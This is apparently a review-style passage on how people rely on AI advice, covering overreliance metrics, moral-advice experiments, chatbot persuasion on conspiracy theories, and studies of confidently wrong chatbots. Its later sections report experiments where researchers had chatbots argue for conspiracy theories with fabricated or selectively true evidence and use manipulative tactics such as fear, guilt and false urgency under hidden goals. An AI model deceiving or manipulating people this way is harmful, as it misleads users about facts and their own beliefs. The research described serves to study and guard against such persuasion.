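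For this reason, many researchers ask participants for an answer before showing them the advice. Suppose a nurse answers 100 questions with two options each, sees an AI system's answers, and may then change hers. Initially, she and the AI system are both right on 56 questions and both wrong on 6. Only the AI system is right on 24, and only she is right on 14. She never changes an answer that the AI system agrees with. When they disagree, she switches to its answer in 12 of the 24 cases where it is right and 7 of the 14 where it is wrong.

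*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives formulas for several of the measures that researchers would use here:

| Measure | Calculation | Nurse's result |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement fraction | Final answers that match the AI's / all answers | 81 / 100 = 81% |
| Overreliance | Incorrect AI answers accepted / all incorrect AI answers | 13 / 20 = 65% |
| Underreliance | Correct AI answers rejected / all correct AI answers | 12 / 80 = 15% |
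| Switch fraction | Switches to the AI's answer / first answers that differ from it | 19 / 38 = 50% |
| Relative AI reliance | Switches to a correct AI answer / cases where only the AI was right at first | 12 / 24 = 50% |
| Relative self-reliance | Correct first answers kept / cases where only the person was right at first | 7 / 14 = 50% |

When the nurse disagrees with the AI system, she switches to its answer half the time, whether or not it is right. Over all 100 questions, she accepts 85% of the correct advice and 65% of the incorrect advice, but this apparent ability to tell them apart comes entirely from what she already knew.

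The six questions that she and the AI both got wrong count towards her overreliance, even though the advice did not change her mind on them. Raees and Papangelis found that ten of their 22 studies used this older count, and another ten used the two relative measures, which exclude such cases. Two studies could therefore report different levels of overreliance for the same behaviour.

The AI system is also less accurate when it disagrees with the person. It is right on 80% of all the questions but only 24 of the 38 disagreements (63%), because disagreements exclude the easy questions that both got right. In the datasets of Berger and colleagues, the AI systems were right 77% of the time overall and about 62% of the time when they disagreed with the person. Someone who knows only the overall accuracy will therefore overestimate how often the advice is right in the cases where she has to decide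 whether to follow it.

### A benchmark for reliance

We still don't know how well the nurse could have done. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by comparing people with an ideal decision-maker, who sees the case, the person's own first answer and the AI system's answer. The ideal decision-maker knows how likely each answer is to be right given this information, and picks the better one.

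Guo and colleagues address a contradiction in earlier research. When people with an AI adviser do worse than the AI system alone, they seem to have followed it too little. Yet in several such studies, most of the loss came from following wrong advice, which looks like overreliance. They resolve this by treating how often people follow the AI system and when they choose to follow it as separate problems.

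Suppose that in 18 of the nurse's 38 disagreements, the AI system's answer contains a visible warning, such as the name of a drug the patient isn't taking. It is right in only 6 of those 18 cases, but in 18 of the other 20. Four scores are then needed:

- The *baseline* is the score from always following whichever of the two is better overall. Here that is the AI system, with 80 out of 100.
- The *benchmark* is the ideal decision-maker's score. She follows the AI system in the 20 disagreements without a warning and keeps the nurse's answer in the other 18, which gives 56 + 18 + 12 = 86.
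- The *mis-reliant benchmark* is the best score for someone who follows the AI system as often as the nurse does, in 19 of the 38 disagreements. If she picks the 19 from the cases without a warning, she can expect to score 85.2.
- The nurse's actual score is 56 + 12 + 7 = 75.

Guo and colleagues divide the shortfall into two losses, measured against the improvement that was possible over the baseline:

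reliance loss = (benchmark − mis-reliant benchmark) / (benchmark − baseline)

discrimination loss = (mis-reliant benchmark − actual score) / (benchmark − baseline)

The nurse fell 11 points short of the benchmark. She lost 0.8 of a point by following the AI system slightly too often or too rarely (a reliance loss of about 0.13) and 10.2 points by following it in the wrong cases (a discrimination loss of 1.7). The two losses add up to more than 1 because she did worse than she would have done by always following the AI system. Trusting it a little more or less would hardly help her, and she needs to notice the warnings instead.

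Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern when they reanalyzed a 2021 experiment by Gagan Bansal and others, in which people answered law-school admission questions with an AI system's help. Adding explanations improved people's answers when the system was right and worsened them when it was wrong, with no overall benefit. Bansal and his co-authors suspected overreliance. Guo and colleagues found that people did follow the system more often than the ideal decision-maker would have, but that this reduced their performance very little. Most of their loss came from choosing the wrong questions on which to follow it.

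The hotel-review experiment was a poor test of human judgement because participants could gain almost nothing by choosing when to follow the AI system. The system was right 87% of the time and unaided people about 51%, so the benchmark was barely above the score from always following the system.

Discrimination loss is the closest of these measures to uncritical trust, because it shows what people lost by not using the information in front of them. But the ideal decision-maker may use patterns that no ordinary person could see. The ideal decision-maker's score is also hard to estimate when every case is different, as with hotel reviews. Guo and colleagues calculated an upper limit for this score by treating the outcome of each case as foreseeable, and a lower limit by grouping similar cases. They based their main results on the upper limit but report that the lower limit supported the same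 conclusions.

The framework also assumes a choice between two answers, so it doesn't cover someone who settles on a figure between her own and the AI system's. It also doesn't explain why a loss occurs. A person may follow wrong advice because she misjudges the AI system or herself. On the influence view, she may also have been swayed by the AI system's manner, and only the tests that change the speaker or the reasons could reveal that.

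### Questionnaires, agreement rates and chat logs

Many studies also ask people how much they trust the AI system. These questionnaires measure an attitude, usually towards the system as a whole, while reliance is something people do with a particular answer. Groups A and B could give the same trust ratings and still treat wrong answers very differently. Raees and Papangelis conclude that trust ratings don't show whether people rely on AI systems appropriately. For example, a person may give a high rating to a system that tends to agree with her, even if she has never assessed its advice.

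People can also be wrong about why they accepted a claim. A user charmed by a chatbot's manner may sincerely say that its explanation convinced her. Satisfaction is no more reliable as a measure. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) describes an experiment in which people searching for cars were more satisfied with a chatbot-style search tool than with ordinary search, even when their decisions were less accurate.

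Agreement rates measure behaviour, but they include cases where the person and the AI system agreed by coincidence. The nurse's final answer matched the AI system's in 81 cases, but in 62 of those she had already given that answer. Agreement rates also don't show how the person reached the final answer. Blanchard and colleagues distinguish between doubting an answer, checking it and relying on it. Someone may doubt an answer and rely on it anyway, or reject it without checking. Nearly all the studies they reviewed measured reliance, but few measured doubt directly.

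How often people agree with a chatbot and how often they check outside sources can change independently. Villavicencio and colleagues showed people different displays of a chatbot's uncertainty. One display made people agree with the chatbot more often, while another made them check outside sources less without making them agree more. Recording only agreement would have missed the second effect.

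Chat logs record what people type in their ordinary use of a chatbot, including follow-up questions and objections, so they are useful for studying trust outside the laboratory. But they don't show what the user believed beforehand or did afterwards. A father who asks about his child's medicine and replies "thanks, I'll do that" may then read the leaflet and give a different dose, while another who asks three sceptical questions may still do whatever the chatbot suggested. Yazan and colleagues partly addressed this with a browser extension that recorded which web pages participants visited. This is more exact than asking people whether they checked, but it would still miss offline checks such as reading the leaflet or calling a pharmacist.

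Acceptance is also harder to measure in long conversations, which may contain no single piece of advice to accept or reject. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, point out that a user may adopt one sentence of a reply and reject another, or keep the chatbot's framing of a problem after rejecting its solution. They suggest comparing the user's drafts with the final text and tracking how suggestions spread over several turns. These methods could measure how much of a chatbot's output a user adopted, but not whether the user had good reason to adopt it.

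For personal advice, which often has no right answer, Ibrahim and colleagues propose judging reliance by its results. Someone who relied on a chatbot and didn't get the outcome she wanted would have overrelied on it. This measure can be used when nobody can mark the answers, but it doesn't separate overreliance from bad luck. A woman would have overrelied if she took sound advice about a job and lost the job when the firm unexpectedly closed, but not if she took reckless advice that happened to work out.

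## Does the speaker or the argument change people's minds?

In experiments on moral dilemmas, people have followed a chatbot's advice about as readily without an argument for it as with one. Studies of political opinions and conspiracy theories seem to conflict with this, because chatbots there appear to persuade people mainly by giving them facts.

### Moral advice with and without an argument

In 2023, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl ran an experiment with 1,269 people, which they describe in *ChatGPT’s advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025). Each participant read a dilemma about sacrificing one life to save others, along with advice on it, and then judged whether the sacrifice was right. The advice was either for or against the sacrifice, and came with or without a short argument. The researchers attributed it to either ChatGPT or a moral advisor, which made eight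 groups.

| Named source | Argument given? | Endorsed the sacrifice after advice for it | Endorsed it after advice against it | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Yes | 70% | 27% | 43 points |
| ChatGPT | No | 77% | 23% | 54 points |
| Moral advisor | Yes | 75% | 18% | 57 points |
| Moral advisor | No | 78% | 19% | 59 points |

The gap was slightly larger without the argument for both sources, whereas it should have been smaller if the argument was what persuaded people. With only about 160 people in each group, that difference could be due to chance, but a rough calculation from these percentages suggests that the argument widened the gap by three points at most. On average, the gap was about ten points wider for the moral advisor than for ChatGPT, which is close to the limit of what chance might produce.

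People also followed the moral advisor when no argument was given, so the effect isn't limited to chatbots. Krügel and his co-authors suggest that any advice gives people an easy way out of a hard dilemma, which they justify to themselves afterwards. The journal version, *Justification optional* (2026), keeps the conclusion that people accepted reasoned advice no more readily than unreasoned advice.

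A less troubling explanation is that readers supplied the missing argument themselves. Anyone who reads such a dilemma can see that the sacrifice would save more lives but would also mean killing somebody, so the bare advice may only have drawn readers' attention to one of two considerations they already knew. The experiment also had no group that received no advice, so it can't show how far either recommendation moved people from what they would have said on their own.

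Asking people whether the advice swayed them reveals little about whether it did. In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, summarised in Scimex's *Could ChatGPT influence our moral judgements?*, 80% of participants said that ChatGPT's statement had not influenced them. But the answers they said they would have given without reading it also leaned towards that statement.

### Good reasons, no reasons and absurd reasons

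*People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) used smaller dilemmas that someone might really take to a chatbot. In one, a person has agreed to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200, then discovers it would sell for $300 online. GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, wrote four sentences of advice for the selfish option and four for the generous one.

In the first study, 189 people in the UK read advice that supposedly came from either ChatGPT or "Frederick Shields, who holds a PhD in philosophy". They then marked what should be done on a 100-point scale. Those who read the selfish advice ended up 13 to 15 points closer to the selfish end than those who read the generous advice. The name made no detectable difference to their answers, even though participants rated Shields as the more reliable adviser. *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026)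 found something similar among 6,896 people in 12 countries, who trusted AI advisers less than human ones but still tended to move towards the AI advice.

The second study varied the adviser's track record. Its 490 participants answered a dilemma, then tried out a chatbot called AdviceAI, which gave half of them useful answers and the other half nonsense. When one participant asked how to deal with teammates who weren't pulling their weight, the bad version recommended daily interpretive dance sessions and at least three varieties of potted plant. On a scale from −50 to 50, participants rated the bad version's advice at −33 on average and the good version's at 38. Everyone then saw the same sensible advice about the original dilemma, attributed to AdviceAI, and answered the dilemma again.

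AdviceAI's bad record had no detectable effect on its influence. People's answers differed by about 24 points between the selfish and generous advice when AdviceAI had a good record, and by about 29 points when it had a bad one. Given the margin of error, the bad record might have reduced the advice's effect by about five points, but probably not by more.

This seems to be a problem for the deference view, which implies that such a poor record should matter a lot. But the final advice contained reasons, and a reason can be good even if its source is unreliable. Participants also thought better of AdviceAI once it had said something sensible, and their average rating of the bad version rose from −33 to about zero. This is consistent with earlier research by Collins, Hahn and colleagues on how people judge a source by its claims.

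In the third study, 663 people used only the good version of AdviceAI and then received selfish advice in one of three forms. One group read the same good reasons as before. A second read the recommendation followed by a similarly long restatement of the dilemma. The third read absurd reasons, for example that laptops become sentient and resent being sold for only $200, or that fortune-telling squirrels favour the higher price.

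The recommendation without reasons moved people about 7 points towards the selfish option. Good reasons moved them about 10 points, judging from the published averages, and Landes and colleagues found no significant difference between the two. But a rough calculation from the published results suggests that the true effect of good reasons could be anywhere from about one point smaller than that of no reasons to seven points larger, which would double the effect. The recommendation without reasons also wasn't entirely free of them, because the restated dilemma mentioned that the laptop would sell for $300 online, which is the whole case for the selfish option.

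People given the absurd reasons moved about 7 points in the opposite direction, towards keeping the promise. Landes and colleagues had not predicted this and advise caution in interpreting it. It is safer to conclude that the absurd reasons failed to persuade than that they reliably move people the other way.

### What "not blindly" means

Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to each piece of advice if it "seems good enough". They compare this to glancing over code a chatbot has written to check that it won't obviously fail, without working out whether it will succeed. On their account, people follow the recommendation because the chatbot made it, and the chatbot's reasons matter only if something about them looks wrong.

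In the terms used earlier, these participants were critical about one sign of error, the squirrels, and apparently uncritical about another, the chatbot's record. But the squirrels were very easy to notice. Most bad advice has less obvious flaws, such as a misleading comparison or a missing consideration, and the study can't show whether people would have noticed those.

The case for deference also has a gap, because every group that received sensible advice had either a decent argument or a decent track record to rely on. In the second study, the people who had seen AdviceAI fail received good reasons, and in the third, the people who received no reasons had seen it do well. A careful person who used whichever was available would produce much the same results as someone who simply went along with the advice. Telling the two apart would require a group that saw AdviceAI fail and then received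 its verdict about the laptop without any reasons. Those people should hardly change their minds if the deference view is right, but they might change them as much as everyone else if the influence view is right.

An adviser's record on moral questions is also harder to check. A nurse can find out how often her colleague was right about doses, but nobody has a list of correct answers to moral dilemmas. AdviceAI's record consisted mostly of practical advice, which may be a poor guide to its moral judgment. Landes and colleagues also think that deference is worse in morality than in physics, even when the adviser is right. It would be odd to believe that eating meat is wrong solely because a friend says so, and someone who forms her moral beliefs that way may never understand why anything is wrong.

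The people most easily persuaded may be those who were least sure to begin with. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026) asked 130 people in Japan about two versions of the trolley problem, in which one death would save five people. ChatGPT then argued against each person's answers. About 32% reversed their judgment about diverting the trolley with a switch, and about 37% reversed their judgment about pushing a man off a footbridge to stop it. People were more likely to change their minds if they had been less confident or had found the question harder, but their general trust in AI did not predict whether they would. Every participant received an argument, so the results don't show how many would have changed their minds if ChatGPT had disagreed without giving reasons, or if they had only been asked again.

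### Conversations full of facts

In 2024 Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported that short conversations with a chatbot reduced belief in conspiracy theories by about 20% on average. Landes and colleagues note that the effect had not significantly faded two months later. Research on politics suggests that such conversations work mainly by presenting facts. According to *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a large 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues found that a chatbot's persuasiveness depended mainly on how rich in facts its answers were. Using a larger model or tailoring the message to the individual mattered less. Lin and colleagues likewise found that chatbots swayed voters in the United States, Canada and Poland by presenting relevant facts and evidence.

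This seems to favour the argument over the speaker, but a stream of facts could persuade people in two ways. The facts might support the conclusion, or they might make the speaker sound like an expert, so that people accept the conclusion on trust. A chatbot can produce figures, names and dates faster than any human debater, so it could have an advantage either way. Counting the facts in an answer doesn't show which explanation is right.

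Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, compared how well chatbots argue for and against conspiracy theories. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, rated their belief in it from 0 to 100, discussed it with a chatbot, and then rated their belief again. The researchers had told the chatbot to argue either against the theory or for it, which they call "bunking". A separate AI system with web access checked the chatbots' claims and classified 91% of the theories as false.

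The first three experiments involved 2,724 Americans and used GPT-4o. A version without its usual safeguards raised belief roughly as much as it lowered it among the 1,092 people who used it. The standard version had a similar effect. A fourth experiment, with 1,272 people, used newer models that were allowed to invent evidence.

| Chatbot | Change in belief when arguing for the theory | Change when arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
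|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without its usual safeguards | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |

In the first experiment, large changes in belief were more common when the chatbot argued for the truth, which the averages don't show. Of the people who heard the case against their theory, 16% moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. But people rated the arguments of the misleading chatbot, which supported their theory, as stronger and more informative, and their trust in AI rose more after talking to it. They also considered it no more biased than the chatbot that argued against the theory. Costello and colleagues point out that people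 had picked theories they half believed, so the misleading chatbot was agreeing with them while the other one was telling them they might be wrong.

### Making the chatbot stick to the truth

The third experiment comes closest to changing the argument while keeping the speaker the same. Participants talked to the same standard GPT-4o, but the researchers had told it to use only accurate and truthful arguments. It became much less persuasive when arguing for the conspiracy theories and remained about as persuasive when arguing against them.

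Part of the drop came from the roughly 15% of conversations in which GPT-4o didn't argue for the theory, often because it began setting out the facts and ended up arguing against it. Belief fell by 14 points in those conversations. But even when GPT-4o did argue for the theory, its effect was only 64% of what it had been without the instruction. If people had been responding only to a fluent speaker and the side it took, the instruction shouldn't have made this difference, so the content of the argument evidently mattered. The instruction may also have made GPT-4o sound more hesitant, however, which could account for some of the loss.

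An argument can create a false impression using only true statements, which Costello and colleagues call paltering. For example, a chatbot might mention that governments have run secret experiments on their citizens and leave out everything that counts against the conspiracy theory it is arguing for. In the quarter of conversations where the arguments for conspiracy theories were most accurate, belief still rose by about 11 points in each of the first two experiments and by 5 in the third.

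Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief the most of the three newer models in the table, although its proportion of false claims was about half that of the other two. That is only three models, and they differ in many ways besides honesty, but the result fits the idea that claims persuade people by sounding factual, whether or not they are true. The researchers told OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to argue for the theories, but it mostly refused and argued against them instead. People who talked to it ended up believing their theory 14 points less.

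The speaker also mattered to some extent. When Costello and colleagues pooled all four experiments, they found that people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in both directions, while frequent users of AI were harder to persuade. If people had judged the arguments entirely on their merits, their prior trust in AI shouldn't have mattered. But this was a correlation, and people who trust AI more may be easier for anyone to persuade.

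People were more careful about what they would say in public. In the fourth experiment, they wrote a mock social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they would be to share it. After a conversation against the theory, the share of people who would post in favour of it fell by 24 percentage points. After a conversation for it, that share rose by only about 9 points with Claude and with Grok, and neither increase was statistically significant. Costello and colleagues suggest that people worry about their reputations. Posting a claim means vouching for it, in the sense that matters to the assurance view, and many people seem willing to privately consider a theory more likely without being willing to vouch for it.

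### Whether manipulative tactics add anything

A speaker can also try to change people's minds by frightening them or making them feel guilty. Akbulut and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, tested this in nine studies with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, using the model Gemini 3 Pro. The topics were public policy, investments and dietary supplements. About a third of the participants read one-sided information on cards. Another third talked to the model when it had a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy, and instructions not to deceive anyone. The remaining third talked to the model when it had a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative tactics to achieve it.

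The researchers asked for people's opinions before and after, and also gave them chances to act, such as signing a petition about the policy or donating part of their payment to a charity that supported their side. The petitions, charities, funds and supplements were all invented, as the researchers explained at the end.

The researchers used another language model to look for eight tactics in the policy conversations, including appeals to fear and guilt, pressure to conform, and false urgency. At least one appeared in 30.3% of responses when the model in the conversation was told to use them and in 8.8% when it wasn't. Yet on policy questions, both versions did better than the cards by about the same amount. On investments, the manipulative version was better at strengthening opinions people already held, but not at reversing them or getting people to stake their money. It reversed more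 opinions than either alternative only on supplements.

Some tactics may have been counterproductive. People changed their beliefs less often when the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more often when it maligned other people or cast doubt on the person's surroundings. None of the tactics was significantly correlated with what people did. The differences in belief are only correlations, and the causation could run the other way. If the model used fear mainly when people resisted, appeals to fear would seem ineffective even if they helped to persuade.

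The frequency of manipulative tactics therefore didn't consistently predict success. This counts against a version of the influence view in which emotional pressure is the main thing that persuades people. It is weaker evidence against the versions discussed earlier, which concern a speaker's standing, confidence and fluency, because none of those was among the eight tactics. It also doesn't show that the arguments persuaded people, because the chatbot differed from the cards in being interactive and able to answer objections, as well as in what it said.

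The comparison also depended on where the information on the cards supposedly came from. In the supplement studies, the cards were presented as quotes from focus group members and were unusually persuasive. Akbulut and colleagues think this may be one reason the chatbot did so poorly by comparison. Results also differed between countries, particularly between India and the other two. In *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, a post about the research, King (2026) cautions that behaviour in a controlled setting doesn't necessarily predict real-world behaviour.

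### Do moral dilemmas differ from factual disputes?

Arguments may matter less in moral decisions, which would reconcile these findings. Someone deciding whether to keep a promise to an uncle already has all the facts, because the dilemma states them, so she learns nothing new from four sentences about trust and integrity. Someone who wonders whether the government is hiding something lacks information, and a chatbot can supply it, or seem to. If this explanation is right, adding an argument should change more minds in a factual dispute than in a moral one.

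The findings on trust in AI also fit this explanation. Trust predicted who changed their minds about conspiracy theories, where people had to take the chatbot's word for its facts, but not who reversed their judgment in Tamura and colleagues' trolley problems, where they could assess the argument themselves. However, the trolley study had only 130 participants and could have missed a modest effect.

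But the subject can't be the whole explanation, because people also follow bare verdicts on factual questions. In the experiments that Berger and colleagues reanalysed, participants sometimes gave up their own answer for an AI system's, and some of them had seen only the verdict. People had little at stake in those questions, such as whether a hotel review was fake, and not much of an opinion about them. Someone who has suspected for years that the moon landing was staged may need more than a chatbot's verdict to change their mind.

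The experiments also differ in how much argument people received, not just in subject matter. The moral studies compared short messages with and without an argument attached. In the conspiracy studies, people had a conversation containing about a dozen checkable claims relevant to their theory. A few sentences of argument might have little effect on people's judgments about any subject, and a dozen specific claims might have a considerable effect even on moral ones. Landes and colleagues think moral persuasion might be stronger in longer conversations.

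The two sets of results may not conflict. Krügel and Landes and their colleagues showed that a verdict can move people without much of an argument. Costello and colleagues never gave anyone a verdict on its own, so their 2026 experiments can't show how much of the effect a verdict alone would have produced. To find out whether the topic makes a difference, researchers would have to cross the two designs, telling some people only that their conspiracy theory is false and giving others a long conversation about the considerations relevant to the uncle and the laptop.

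### Whether a false "fact" is a ground

One participant in the second conspiracy experiment was 49% confident that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. After GPT-4o supported the idea with fabricated evidence, the participant's confidence rose to 99%. It fell to 10% after a second conversation corrected the false claims. This person was clearly responding to something like an argument. But a ground for belief has to bear on whether the claim is true, and it isn't obvious that an invented fact does.

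A nurse who reads a misprinted dose in a dosing table still has a ground for her belief, though a misleading one, because dosing tables are usually right. A chatbot's invented study can give a user a ground in the same way if, as far as the user can tell, the chatbot is usually right about such things. The user's ground is then the chatbot's report of the study, so she is relying on its word. People can seldom check a claim during a conversation, so an argument built from unfamiliar facts depends on trust in the speaker at every step.

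The contrast between speaker and argument is therefore less sharp than it seems. People in both studies may have been accepting whatever was not visibly false. Readers could see for themselves that squirrels don't predict the price of laptops, so the absurd reasons didn't persuade them, while the fabricated evidence worked because readers couldn't see anything wrong with it.

On the deference view, the participants who believed the false facts may have been reasonable, even though they were deceived. When the standard GPT-4o argued against conspiracy theories, only 4.5% of its claims were false, so someone used to it in that role would have had good reason to believe it, but the researchers had secretly changed its instructions. On the assurance view, the participants went wrong if they thought the chatbot was taking responsibility for the truth of what it said. On the influence view, whether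 they went wrong depends on why they believed the false facts. They may have thought the chatbot was reliable, or they may have been ready to believe the same confident paragraph from anyone.

True but selective facts mislead people through a different kind of trust. A user who hears ten facts that favour a theory will be misled if she assumes that the chatbot would have mentioned any important facts on the other side. If she knew that it would argue for the theory whether or not the theory was true, the mere fact that it offered an argument would not be evidence for the theory (the likelihood ratio would be 1). She could still learn something from the strength of the case, provided that the chatbot couldn't invent evidence.

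In the first experiment, average belief in the theory rose from about 55 to 69 out of 100, which multiplies the odds by about 1.8. If thirteen separate claims produced that rise, participants treated each claim as only about 5% likelier to be made if the theory was true than if it was false. People therefore seem to have discounted the chatbot's claims heavily, or to have been hard to shift for other reasons. Even so, the shift was too large a response to a chatbot that would argue the same side whether or not the theory was true.

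The correction afterwards was also effective, lowering belief by 19 points in the first experiment and leaving people more sceptical than they had been at the start. But the researchers both told participants that the chatbot had misled them and had it rebut its false claims one by one. The admission was higher-order evidence about the speaker, while the rebuttals were evidence about the theory, and either might have been enough to lower belief. A useful test would be to tell people only that the chatbot will mislead them, before the conversation starts. Those who take the speaker's reliability into account should then give its unsupported claims very little weight. If the conversation still persuaded people who had been warned as much as people who hadn't, that would support the influence view much more strongly than any of these experiments has.

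## What people do when the AI is wrong

In the conspiracy experiments, researchers had told the chatbot to mislead people. Chatbots also give wrong answers without anyone intending it, usually to people who wanted help. Two series of experiments from 2026 recreated this situation, one with reasoning problems and the other with questions about films.

### Reasoning problems with an optional chatbot

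The Cognitive Reflection Test consists of problems that each have a tempting wrong answer, which a little arithmetic can rule out. For example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs five cents, but many people first think it costs ten, which would bring the total to $1.20. Shaw and Nave used seven reworded problems of this kind in three experiments. They preregistered all three, meaning that they recorded their hypotheses and planned analyses in advance.

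In the first experiment, 359 people worked on the problems in a university laboratory, and 238 of them could choose to consult a chatbot, GPT-4o, within the survey. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some problems, picked at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others, always with a short explanation.

People who had the chatbot consulted it on slightly more than half of the problems. When they did, they gave its answer 92.7% of the time if it was right and 79.8% of the time if it was wrong. People without a chatbot solved 45.8% of the problems. Those who had one solved 71.0% of the problems on which it was right, 25 percentage points more, and 31.5% of those on which it was wrong, 14 points fewer (the paper's abstract gives 15).

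The 79.8% figure overstates how many people the chatbot misled. Its wrong answers were the ones people tend to give anyway, and people without a chatbot got more than half of the problems wrong. Shaw and Nave didn't ask for an answer before the consultation, so they couldn't separate people who changed their minds from people who would have made the same mistake alone. If people did as well as the unaided group when they didn't consult the chatbot, they solved about 19% of the problems on which they consulted it and it was wrong, compared with 46% for the unaided group. On this rough estimate, its wrong answers led them to give about 27 fewer correct answers per hundred such problems, losing more than half of those they would have got right alone.

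Even this unreliable chatbot seems to have helped on balance. If it was right half the time, people who had it solved about 51% of the problems, compared with 46% for people without it. If people had used it at the same rates, it would have helped as long as it was right more than about 36% of the time.

People with the chatbot also reported higher overall confidence, averaging 77.0% compared with 65.3% for people without it. Those who happened to get more wrong answers from it were not detectably less confident. Confidence exceeded accuracy by about 20 points without the chatbot and about 26 points with it, so slightly less than half of the extra confidence was matched by extra accuracy. In the third experiment, which asked for confidence after each problem, people were about as confident when the chatbot was wrong as when it was right.

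### Time limits, money and feedback

In the second experiment, some of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds per problem. In the third, some of the 450 participants earned 20 cents for each correct answer, with a chance to win $20, and found out after each problem whether they had got it right.

| Experiment and condition | Followed the chatbot when it was right | Followed it when it was wrong |
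|---|---|---|
| First | 92.7% | 79.8% |
| Second, no time limit | 80.3% | 74.6% |
| Second, 30 seconds per problem | 67.4% | 72.3% |
| Third, no payment or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% |
| Third, payment and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% |

All of these rates cover only the problems on which people consulted the chatbot. Shaw and Nave also pool the three experiments. In the pooled data, when the chatbot was wrong, people followed its answer in 73.2% of cases, rejected it and found the right answer in 19.7%, and rejected it but still got the problem wrong in 7.1%.

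The time limit made people worse at the problems, whether or not they had help. On a problem that everyone solved alone, accuracy fell from 46.9% to 32.6%. The limit did not detectably change how selectively people followed the chatbot. In the pooled analysis, however, people under the time limit replaced its wrong answer with the right one only 6.2% of the time. Some of the failures may be problems they didn't finish, which Shaw and Nave counted as wrong.

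Payment and feedback had a much larger effect. People rejected more than twice as many of the chatbot's wrong answers and followed slightly more of its right ones, so they were better at telling the two apart (d′ rose from about 0.3 to 1.2). But they were also much better at solving the problems themselves. They scored 64.2% on the problem without a chatbot, compared with 42.4% for people without payment and feedback. Some of their apparent improvement in judging the chatbot's answers may therefore have come from solving the problems on their own.

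Shaw and Nave always combined payment with feedback, so we can't tell from their results which of them mattered. Payment could have made people think harder about each problem, which would mean they had been able to spot many of the errors all along. Alternatively, they may have lacked evidence that there were errors to look for until feedback taught them that the chatbot was unreliable.

### Who followed the wrong answers

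People who said they trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers. In the pooled data, a one-standard-deviation increase in trust was associated with about 4.4 times the odds of following a wrong answer rather than correcting it. People were less likely to follow wrong answers if they had higher fluid intelligence (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems), which Shaw and Nave measured with a two-minute test, or a higher need for cognition (how much a person enjoys effortful thinking).

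In the second experiment, trust was the only one of the three measures that predicted whether people followed the chatbot's advice. People who rarely used the chatbot trusted AI less than those who used it often, but the two groups scored about the same on fluid intelligence.

These correlations are hard to interpret. People rated their trust in AI after they had finished the problems, so those who followed the chatbot may have reported more trust because it had seemed helpful. More intelligent participants may have resisted wrong answers because they could solve the problems themselves, which gave them grounds that others lacked for disagreeing. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that Shaw and Nave did not test whether human-like cues cause people to surrender.

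### Film questions and the option of not answering

Participants in Shaw and Nave's experiments had to give an answer or get the problem wrong. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, let people decline to answer. Declining because one does not know enough is called *suspension of judgement*. The researchers included blank responses, random typing and statements such as "I don't know" in this category, but they counted a hesitant guess as an answer.

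Their five experiments, with 3,132 people in total, all used the same six questions about small visual details in films. One asked about the colour of the team's kit in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and another about the pet of a character called Asenath in *Joseph: King of Dreams*. The researchers expected that little text online would mention such details, so a language model would make up answers. Step 3.5 Flash, the model they used, did so almost every time. It gave Asenath's pet as a monkey, a falcon and a dove in different answers, but in the film she has a cat.

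In Study 1a, people could send each question to the model and read its reply before answering. The model failed to respond to about 10% of requests, so Study 1b and the later experiments showed one of three recorded replies to each question, chosen at random. In Studies 2 to 4, some participants also gained ten cents for a right answer, lost ten for a wrong one, and lost nothing if they suspended judgement.

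| Study | Money at stake? | Suspended judgement without AI | With AI | Correct without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | No | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b | No | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2 | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4 | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

In every experiment, people almost never suspended judgement when the AI was available. How far the rate fell depends on how willing people were to suspend judgement without the AI, which varied a good deal. The largest drop was in Study 1b, from 44% to 3%, and the smallest was in Study 2, from 17% to 1% without stakes. Only Study 2 measured confidence, and Marcoccia and colleagues suspect that the confidence question encouraged people to guess.

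Without the AI or any stakes, people in Study 2 were 29.6% confident on average and answered correctly 28% of the time, so they had a fairly accurate idea of how little they knew. With the AI, their confidence rose to 75.9% and their accuracy fell to 10%. That gap of about 66 points was much larger than in Shaw and Nave's experiments, where the chatbot was right about half the time.

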